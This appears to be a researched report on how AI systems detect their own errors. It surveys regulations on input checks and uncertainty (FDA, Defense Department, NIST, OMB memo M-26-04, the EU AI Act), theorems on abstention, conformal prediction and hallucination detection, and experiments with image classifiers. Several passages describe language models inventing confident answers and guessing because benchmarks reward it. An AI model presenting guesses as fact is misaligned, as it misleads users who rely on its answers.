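### Medical devices

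To sell some types of medical device, a maker must meet "special controls" set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and some of these concern the quality of the device's inputs. For software that looks for irregular heart rhythms in the pulse signal from a wearable optical sensor, the maker's tests must show that the device can detect whether the signal is good enough (21 CFR 870.2790). For over-the-counter electrocardiogram software, clinical tests must show that it can obtain a recording fit for analysis (21 CFR 870.2345).

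The rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs (21 CFR 886.1100) gives more of the responsibility to people. The maker must specify the minimum camera hardware, train operators to take good pictures, and plan for component failures that could produce an incorrect report.

None of these three rules explicitly requires a device to refuse a bad input, but refusal is the obvious way to comply. A maker would have trouble defending a device that could detect an unusable signal but diagnosed from it anyway.

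An input check would pass a sharp retinal photograph even if the network then missed a small haemorrhage in it. Makers of retinal software must measure such misses in clinical tests, as part of sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the software identifies). But the rule sets no minimum sensitivity and doesn't require makers to measure what share of wrong results the software flags.

### Weapons

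In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires the department to design AI with the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and with a way to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

Taken literally, this standard is demanding, because a weapon would need some representation of what its commander intended and information about what happened after it acted to detect an unintended consequence. The principle does not specify a detection rate or a test.

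Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is more specific and binds the department's organisations as internal policy. Its 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Checks on time and area won't detect that a weapon has mistaken a bus for a military lorry inside the permitted area.

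The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to include that mistake. It covers any inability to perform as intended, and the causes it lists include malfunctions, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The department must test weapons in realistic conditions and keep the probability of failure low, and some weapons need approval from senior officials. But the directive sets no limit on the number of failures that a weapon does not detect.

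### Knowledge limits

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a "knowledge limits" principle that is very close to selective prediction. It requires that a system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

NIST illustrates this with software that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the software should report that it found no bird. If a photograph shows a bird but is too blurred to identify the species, the software should report that. Neither safeguard would catch a confident error, such as labelling a clear picture of a sparrow as a finch. NIST lets the designer decide how much confidence is enough.

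NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) uses the same term but assigns the work to organisations. They should document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output (MAP 2.2), and demonstrate that the system can fail safely, particularly beyond those limits (MEASURE 2.6). The remaining risk should not exceed a tolerance that the organisation sets for itself. Both documents are voluntary, although a buyer can make the framework a condition of a contract.

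### Chatbots that the US government buys

US procurement policy now requires government chatbots to express doubt in some cases. President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 set two principles for large language models in government, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply them. Under the truth-seeking principle, models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

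The memo binds federal agencies, which must write the principles into contracts that bind their vendors. The model is the subject of that sentence, but a model can't owe a legal duty. The memo covers any language model that an agency procures, with some exceptions. Agencies need not apply it to models they acquire under a free open-source licence, though they should still check those models. It also exempts national security systems, for which it refers agencies to other policies, including Directive 3000.09.

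The dates are as follows:

1. Since 11 December 2025, new solicitations and orders for language models have had to include the contract terms.
2. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles.
3. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one.
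4. On 11 December 2027 the memo lapses, unless the director of the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise.

The March deadline thus applied to agency policies, and older contracts may still lack the terms.

#### Uncertain sources and an ignorant model

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty applies when the available reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. Historians give conflicting death tolls for many medieval battles, so a model that states one figure without comment breaks the rule. But suppose a user asks who was mayor of a small town in 1931, and the model never learned the name and invents one. If the town's records are complete and consistent, the duty, read literally, doesn't apply. The invented name does break the separate requirement to be truthful, which obliges the model to give correct answers but not to admit ignorance.

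An agency could read "incomplete" more broadly, to include information missing from the model. This reading would fit the order's stated aim of reliable outputs, but it would be much harder to comply with, because the model would have to detect when it lacks information, such as the mayor's name. A disagreement among historians is easier to report because it appears in the texts the model was trained on or has retrieved.

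EASA makes a related distinction for aircraft between aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the data such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Epistemic uncertainty can arise, for instance, when the training data doesn't cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). EASA addresses it mainly before deployment, through its objectives for training data and testing.

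#### The evidence vendors supply

Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way for users to send feedback, and a summary document known as a model, system or data card. The cards often include benchmark scores, but the memo doesn't specify which benchmarks.

An agency may ask for more if its planned use warrants it. Two of the optional items come close to the uncertainty duty. Vendors can disclose the standing instructions that tell a model how to respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These show what the developer told the model to do, but not how often the model follows them. Vendors can also supply scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The question about the mayor isn't ambiguous, because it has only one possible meaning.

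None of these items requires a measure of abstention, meaning how often a model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. A vendor might choose an honesty benchmark that includes it, but an accuracy score alone would not distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the first gets the other 100 wrong and the second declines to answer them. Both score 90% if the benchmark counts only correct answers, but their selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 10% for the first and zero for the second. An agency would also need to know how often a model hedges on questions it could have answered, because a model that attached a warning to every reply would acknowledge all uncertainty but be of little use.

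The optional evidence may emphasize bias because of the order's political background. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*. Vendors still have reason to take the whole memo seriously, since an agency can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

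#### How one agency wrote the contract

The duty to acknowledge uncertainty became weaker when the Department of Energy turned the memo into contract language. Its letter to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (8 May 2026), includes "acknowledging uncertainty" in its definition of truth-seeking. The attached contract clause omits those words and defines truth-seeking as an orientation towards "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations".

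The contractor must document known failure modes and the subjects on which the system is less reliable, and warn users about them. It must also avoid designs that obscure the limits of the system's reliability. The department could argue that a chatbot obscures those limits when it invents answers in a confident tone, but the clause does not directly require the model to express doubt about a particular answer. Users warned that the system is less reliable on local history, for example, would still not know which mayor's name it had made up.

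The clause also relies on people to find errors. If the government notifies the contractor of repeated or systemic inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at no extra cost. The government can withhold payment if the contractor fails to comply. The clause requires tests with ambiguous and straightforward prompts, but these check for ideological neutrality.

The Department of Energy's letter is stricter in some respects than memo M-26-04. The department's solicitations should include minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, and its AI systems need to comply with guidance from NIST's voluntary framework. The letter has no expiry date, so it could outlast the memo, but it doesn't yet cover the department's management and operating contracts.

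### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on people to detect problems in high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits, monitor them to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and override or stop them. The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to competent people.

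Article 15 requires the system itself to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. A system can withstand an error without detecting it. For example, if it takes the median of three sensor readings, one wildly wrong reading barely changes the result.

An overseer may miss a failure because the output looks normal, as when software that ranks job applicants wrongly puts a good candidate at the bottom of the list. The provider could add confidence scores to help the overseer, but then detection would again depend partly on the system's assessment of itself. People may also stop checking. EASA warns that users can make errors by trusting an AI output without evaluating it critically. In September, it told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough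 (EASA, 2026).

Neither article sets a detection rate. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's purpose.

Neither article applies yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. The start date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Aviation follows a separate route. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the section of the Act that contains Articles 14 and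 15.

### The duties compared

| Text | Duty | Who bears it | Does it bind? | Nearest thing to a number for missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Monitor inputs, outputs and confidence; diagnose failures | Applicant, through the system's design | No, but EASA may use it in a certification project; formal rules are in draft | Thresholds that the applicant specifies |
| FDA special controls | Show that the device gets or recognises a usable signal, or manage image quality | Maker | Yes, for the device types concerned | Measured performance, with no set minimum |
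| Defense Department principle | Build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences | Department | As internal policy | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | End the engagement or consult an operator if the weapon can't keep within its limits | Department, through the weapon's design | Within the department | None |
| NIST knowledge limits | Operate only in suitable conditions and with enough confidence | System | No | The designer's confidence threshold |
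| NIST risk framework | Document limits and show that the system fails safely | Organisation | No, unless a contract requires it | The organisation's own risk tolerance |
| M-26-04 | Acknowledge uncertainty in the available information | Agency, then vendor by contract | Yes, until 11 December 2027 unless extended | Optional benchmark scores |
| Department of Energy clause | Document limitations and warn users | Contractor | Yes, by contract | Accuracy thresholds in each solicitation |
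| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable people to detect anomalies | Provider; the user organisation assigns overseers | From December 2027 or August 2028 | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Withstand errors and faults | Provider | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The accuracy that the provider declares |

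## What can be proved about knowing when an answer is wrong

A regulator who wanted to set a minimum detection rate would need to know what a system can guarantee. Some theorems provide such guarantees and others rule them out, and nearly all depend on how the inputs a system receives in use relate to the examples it learned from.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d. If the system's best answer has probability p of being correct, then

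expected cost of answering = p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of d. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected loss is 1 − p, so abstaining has the lower expected loss when p < 1 − d. Chow's rule is to abstain in those cases. It minimizes expected loss on every input, so no other rule using the same probabilities can have a lower average loss.

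With d = 0.05, an error is as bad as 20 abstentions, and the system should abstain whenever its top probability is below 95%. The classifier that outputs "pedestrian" at 94% should abstain, because answering has an expected loss of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for abstaining. At 97%, the expected loss from answering is 0.03, so it should answer.

This version penalizes all errors equally. Suppose a classifier assigns 97% probability to "post" and 3% to "pedestrian". If the penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for a post is 100 instead of 1, the expected penalty for answering "post" is 3, and the system should abstain. The same principle applies, but somebody has to set the penalties.

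The rule fails when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a network reports 98% confidence on 1,000 images but gets 100 of them wrong. With d = 0.05, the rule answers all of them for a total loss of 100, while abstaining on all of them would have given a loss of 50. An underconfident network makes the rule abstain too often. If it reports 90% confidence on 1,000 images but would get only 10 wrong, the rule abstains on all of them for a loss of 50, when answering would have given a loss of 10.

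Even a calibrated score can lead to large losses if it doesn't separate errors from correct answers. Suppose a system assigns 96% confidence to each of 1,000 images. It gets 9 of the 900 daylight images and 31 of the 100 dusk images wrong, for a total of 40 errors, as the confidence implies. With a loss of 1 per error and 0.05 per abstention, the system answers every image under Chow's rule, for a total loss of 40. Abstaining on the dusk images would reduce the loss to 9 + 100 × 0.05 = 14, but the score can't distinguish them from the daylight images.

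One way to estimate p for a language model is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong, and the disagreement would have revealed the errors. Had the model produced the same wrong date each time, the estimate would have been close to 100%. According to *The Detectability Gap* (2026), repeated errors are harder to detect than errors that change between attempts.

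### Guarantees on average

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that the drawbacks of switching off an autopilot are hard to quantify. Their method replaces such estimates with a limit on selective risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled examples.

The method searches for a threshold on the score. For each threshold it tries, it counts the n examples that the classifier would answer and the k errors among them. It then calculates the highest true error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving

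Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, the equation simplifies to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. For 1,000 answered examples and δ = 0.001, b is 0.69%. Because the method tries several thresholds, it must divide δ among them. With 5,000 labelled examples, it tries 13 thresholds, which raises the bound in this example to 0.94%.

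The guarantee holds for any score, but a bad score makes it less useful, because the system may have to abstain on most inputs or may never get its error bound down to the chosen limit. On one set of small photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee an error rate below 1% while the system labeled about 79% of the images.

The theorem requires the labelled examples and the later inputs to come independently from the same distribution. It also limits only the average risk, so a system with a guaranteed risk of 1% could make all its errors at dusk.

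Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of abstaining, the system outputs a range or a set of answers that should contain the truth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version, called split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure:

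1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on 99 other patients and record the size of each error.
3. Take the 95th smallest error, say 4 mmHg.
4. For a new patient with a prediction of 12 mmHg, output the range from 8 to 16.

The range contains the true value with at least 95% probability. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients, including the new one, is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. In 95 of those 100 cases, the error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99, which puts the true value inside the range. This holds however inaccurate the model is, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

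A classifier can use the same method to output a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or post", and a set with more than one label can serve as an alarm. But the 95% applies to all inputs together, so the error rate can be above 5% for single-label answers, where the system seems sure. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs get sets with several labels, and those sets always include the correct label. The 500 errors that the guarantee allows could then all fall among the 8,000 single-label answers, an error rate of 6.25%.

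### Guarantees for a single input

To show the problem with averages, Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. A 20-year-old would want a guarantee that holds for people like them. The strongest such guarantee would hold for every possible patient separately, whatever the distribution of the data.

No useful method can guarantee, for every individual input and whatever the data distribution, that its range will contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Any method with this guarantee must output ranges of infinite expected length for almost every input, except inputs with a positive chance of recurring exactly. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. Even if two patients are nearly identical in the data, a finite data set can't rule out a sudden jump in the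 outcome somewhere between them. If a new patient is at that point, only an unlimited range is safe. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still treats this as a fundamental limit.

A natural compromise is to ask for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of the population, so even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. But the ranges are usually far too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if it must guarantee that coverage for every conceivable group of at least that size.

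A maker can avoid this problem by naming a restricted set of groups in advance, such as night, rain and tunnels, then collecting labelled data for each and applying the method separately. Barber and colleagues show that guarantees of this kind are possible, though they become harder to achieve as the collection of groups becomes more complex. For a group that nobody named, the only guarantee is whatever follows from the others.

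### Guarantees for inputs in any order

Some theorems need no assumption about which inputs arrive. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) devised a framework for learners whose own exploration affects the examples they see, as in reinforcement learning. The learner must either predict accurately or output "I don't know". It sees the right answer after each "I don't know", and the number of these outputs must stay below a limit.

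In a toy example, exactly one of eight switches controls a lamp, and a learner has to predict from the switch positions whether the lamp is on. It keeps a list of the switches that fit everything it has seen so far. If all of them imply the same prediction, it answers, and the answer must be correct. If they disagree, it abstains, sees the lamp, and crosses off every switch that implied the wrong result. Each abstention removes at least one switch, so the learner abstains at most seven times and never makes an error, even if an opponent chooses the switch positions.

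The method requires the true rule to be on the list, and nobody has a short list known to include the correct rule for recognising pedestrians. The set of all networks of a given size is a very long list, and for nearly any new image it will contain two networks that fit all the old images but disagree on the new one. A learner that answered only when all the networks that fit the old images agreed would almost always abstain.

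*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) lets the new inputs be arbitrary, even chosen by an opponent who knows the whole system. But the learner must be allowed to abstain and must be given a batch of the new inputs, without labels, before it answers.

A learner needs both the option to abstain and access to the new inputs. Suppose the true rule labels a number positive only if it falls inside one short interval, and all 1,000 training numbers happen to be negative. The interval could be in any gap between them. A learner that hasn't seen the new inputs would have to abstain in every gap, and therefore on nearly everything. If it has the new inputs and hundreds of them fall in one gap, it can abstain there and answer elsewhere. It may still make a few errors in other gaps, where there are few inputs.

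The guarantee bounds both the error rate on the new inputs and the rate of abstention on ordinary ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both bounds shrink in proportion to √(v/n), where n is the number of examples and v measures the complexity of the possible rules. When new inputs resemble the training data, the bound on the error rate shrinks in proportion to v/n instead. For v = 100 and a million examples, these formulas give 1% and 0.01%, so allowing arbitrary inputs makes the error bound 100 times larger.

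Unlabelled inputs are often much easier to get than labelled ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives the example of a platform that trains a message filter on public messages and then uses it on private ones too, which staff may not be allowed to read and label.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually has to learn from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this can work. They extended their theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call detection learnable if one method, given enough familiar examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every situation under consideration.

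No training method can guarantee finding the best detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the two kinds of input can overlap. Suppose 1% of ordinary road images contain strong glare. If unfamiliar images never contain glare, the best detector accepts images with glare. If unfamiliar images always contain glare and are common, the best detector rejects images with glare. The training images are the same in both cases, so no number of them can determine which detector to use.

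The difficulty remains even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could be a rare familiar case or something new. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in this case for a broad class of detectors of limited complexity. For standard fully connected networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images of just 10 by 10 pixels with 256 levels of brightness.

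Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for realistic conditions that make the problem solvable. One is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input. With few training examples it also rejects many familiar inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as examples are added. If the familiar inputs also fit in a region of limited size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

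A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is more plausible when measured in a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. A horse on a motorway may well be far from anything in the training data, but a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard may look much like a sign. The gap can't be verified from training images alone, because they include no unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting false statements

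Learning from correct examples alone poses a similar problem for detecting hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models sometimes produce. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model a detector that receives true statements one at a time and can check which statements a language model produces. The detector must eventually settle on the right verdict, either that everything the model can produce is true or that some of it is false.

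Researchers have proved that a detector given only true statements as examples can reliably identify wrong answers only if it is possible to eventually learn the complete set of truths from those examples. Learning the complete set this way is an old problem in learning theory, and it has no solution for most collections of possible truths.

A small example shows why. Let the "statements" be whole numbers, and let the model produce all of them. Either every number is true or only those up to some limit are. An opponent shows the detector 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every number is true, the detector must eventually answer "no hallucinations", say after 50. The opponent then repeats old numbers until the detector switches to "hallucinations", as it must if 50 is the limit. Next the opponent shows 51 and continues in the same way. The list eventually includes every number, so the correct verdict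 is "no hallucinations", but the detector never stops changing its verdict.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) calls the underlying difficulty over-generalisation. True examples can never contradict a rule that accepts too much.

Detection becomes possible if the detector also receives false statements marked as false. It can then check whether the model produces any of them, and Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every countable collection. They take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited because the detector in the proof only looks statements up. It succeeds because every possible statement eventually arrives with a label, and the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. It also judges the model as a whole, without prompts, so it doesn't flag individual answers.

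### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues connect the errors a model generates with its ability to separate true statements from false ones. They consider a test in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors, picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then

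generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is a form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and under the training data.

To prove this, suppose a share q of the plausible errors is above the threshold. These q|E| errors each have a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them with a probability of at least q. Now suppose a share u of the valid training text is below the threshold. A model with δ = 0 also puts a total probability of u below it. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors account for the rest. The model's generation error rate is therefore at least q + u − |V|/|E|. Its test error rate is (q + u)/2, because each kind of statement makes up half the test, which explains the factor of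 2.

Birthdays are an example of facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model has learned only to reproduce the distribution of text, before any training on feedback. The exact bound is lower and depends on the amount of data. With δ = 0, it is about 18% for 100 million training examples, but only about 8% for a million.

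Under the inequality, a model that fails the validity test must generate errors, but a model that passes it may generate them too. The theorem still allows models that never hallucinate, such as a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program doesn't reproduce the distribution of ordinary text, so its δ is large and the bound doesn't force it to make errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

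Kalai and colleagues attribute language models' tendency to guess rather than say "I don't know" to how the models are graded. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

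They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with the threshold t stated in the question. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

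This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. The loss from an abstention is therefore 1 − t times the loss from an error, so d = 1 − t. For d = 0.05, the penalty t/(1 − t) would be 19 points.

Guessing is provably the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading. Whether deployed models guess for this reason is an empirical question that depends on how far developers train for these scores. A penalty for errors changes only the incentive to guess. A model that is equally confident in its errors and its correct answers can't use the threshold to avoid errors, although it would lose points for them.

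### A car on a new road and a chatbot with a new question

The table shows which theorems apply when a car drives on a road absent from its maker's data, and when a user asks a chatbot something nobody has asked it before. Meeting the premises of an impossibility result is bad news because it means the impossibility applies.

| Result | Main premises | Does the car meet them? | Does the chatbot meet them? |
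|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Correct probabilities and known costs | Not reliably, since calibration elsewhere may not carry over | Not reliably, especially for errors it repeats |
| Selective risk guarantee | Labelled examples and new inputs come independently from one distribution | No | Only if the question comes from the same mix as the labelled ones |
| Conformal prediction | Old and new examples are exchangeable | No | As above |
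| No useful guarantee for each input | No assumption about the distribution; inputs don't recur exactly | Yes | Yes, for a question nobody has asked before |
| "Knows what it knows" | The true rule is in a manageable class; the truth follows each abstention | No | Only in narrow tasks |
| Abstention on arbitrary inputs | A batch of unlabelled new inputs; a true rule of limited complexity | Not on the first drive | The provider may have the batch, but the limit on complexity is doubtful |
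| OOD detection not learnable | Only familiar examples; familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap or lie close together | Yes, unless its maker can show a gap | Yes, since obscure real names resemble invented ones |
| OOD detection with a gap | A known distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Unproven | Unlikely |
| No hallucination detection from true examples | Many possible truths; no labelled errors | The theorem concerns statements, so it doesn't apply directly | Roughly, though the theorem judges whole models without prompts |
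| Detection with labelled errors | Every statement eventually gets a label | Doesn't apply directly | No, since nobody has labelled the new answer |
| Lower bound on generated errors | A calibrated base model; for the birthday version, facts without a pattern | Doesn't apply directly | Only before further training |
| Penalty of t/(1 − t) | The answerer maximises its score and has correct probabilities | Applies to any graded classifier, but the probabilities may be wrong | The incentive works; the probabilities may be wrong |

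Even on familiar roads, the car's neighbouring camera frames resemble each other, so treating every frame of a drive as an independent example would make the calculated error bound far too optimistic. The car's maker should instead sample moments from many separate trips.

If a fleet uploads recordings from the new road, the maker could use these unlabelled inputs to decide where the cars should abstain, though this doesn't help the first car to drive there. A simple version, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggest may be adequate in some applications, trains a second classifier to tell the new recordings from the training data.

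### Why restricted domains are easier

The impossibility theorems on out-of-distribution inputs and false statements all show that every detector fails in at least one of the situations the theorem permits. A designer who needs a detector for one domain can use facts about that domain to rule out many of these situations.

Karbasi and colleagues give an example in which the possible truths are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3, and so on. They mistakenly present this collection as one where detection from true examples is impossible. A detector can calculate the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If the truth is the multiples of 6, the number 6 eventually appears, and from then on the greatest common divisor is 6. The detector can then check the model's outputs one by one for a number that 6 doesn't divide. Unlike the collection with an unknown limit,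 this one has enough structure for true examples to identify the truth.

Real domains also have structure that can make errors easier to detect. A chatbot that answers only arithmetic questions can check itself with a calculator. Images from a factory camera that always photographs the same three parts may be far from any image of a foreign object. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical OOD detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties, and because the situations where the theorems apply may be untypical.

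For a shuttle on a single five-kilometre route, the maker could record trips in every season, label a random sample, and set separate thresholds for rain, dusk and low sun. The guarantees of Geifman and El-Yaniv and of conformal prediction would then be reasonable approximations, as long as the route stayed the same. The operator can check this by labelling a fresh random sample each month. If 3,000 accepted outputs from separate moments contain no error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted outputs that month was below 0.1%. If builders close a lane the next day and send pedestrians into the road, that figure is no longer guaranteed for that stretch, and the operator needs a new sample.

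## Experiments with image classifiers: unsure and unfamiliar inputs

The impossibility theorems concern the hardest cases their premises allow, and real photographs may be easier. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture. Some experiments check whether a confidence score is low when the classifier is wrong. Others check whether it is low when the picture is unlike the training data, which is not what a rule about failures requires.

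### Two experimental designs

To test whether a classifier's confidence score is low when it makes errors, experimenters run it on labelled pictures and withhold answers that score below a threshold. They vary the threshold and plot the error rate of the remaining answers (the selective risk) against the share of pictures answered (the coverage). *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) reduces this curve to one number, the average selective risk over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier labels four pictures and gets only the third most confident answer wrong. The selective risk is 0 if it answers one or two pictures, 1/3 if it answers three and 1/4 if it answers all four, so the average is 0.146. If the error had been the least confident answer, the average would have been 0.063. The average also falls when the classifier makes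 fewer errors, which is reasonable if the aim is to reduce silent failures by any means.

To test how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs, experimenters mix a classifier's ordinary test pictures with pictures from another collection. For example, they might add pictures of house numbers to the test set of a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A common measure sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar pictures, then counts the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. If that share is 20%, the detector rejects 80% of the unfamiliar pictures and 5% of the familiar ones. This measure doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct, so rejecting a familiar picture counts as an error even if the classifier had mislabeled it.

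Guérin and colleagues note that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the highest softmax probability as a rejection score in 2017 and tested it for detecting both misclassified inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution.

### How the main scores work

The highest softmax probability can be high even for meaningless inputs. Many networks consist of units that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Far enough from the training data in any one direction, the logits of such a network change at a constant rate. If the logit for "pedestrian" rises by 3 per unit of distance and the logit for "post" by 1, the gap grows by 2 per unit. Starting from equal logits, the confidence in "pedestrian" is 88% after one unit and 99.995% after five. Pixel values have limits, so a real picture can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, but nothing in the formula makes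 confidence fall with distance.

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It is based on

log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits 4, 1 and 0 is 4.07. Subtracting 4 from each logit lowers this to 0.07 but doesn't change the softmax probabilities, including the 94% for "pedestrian". A detector that uses energy would treat the picture with the lower result as less familiar, because none of its logits is high.

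Other detectors measure distance in the network's internal features. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. From the training pictures, calculate the mean features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary, separately and together.
2. For a new picture with features e, calculate (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c) for each class.
3. Reject the picture if even the smallest result is above a threshold.

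The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures hardly vary. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the result in the first feature and 16 in the second.

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points. Their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. If two networks each give 50% to "pedestrian" and 50% to "post", both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 99% to "pedestrian" and the other 99% to "post", the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute that takes less compute,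 runs one network many times with random units switched off.

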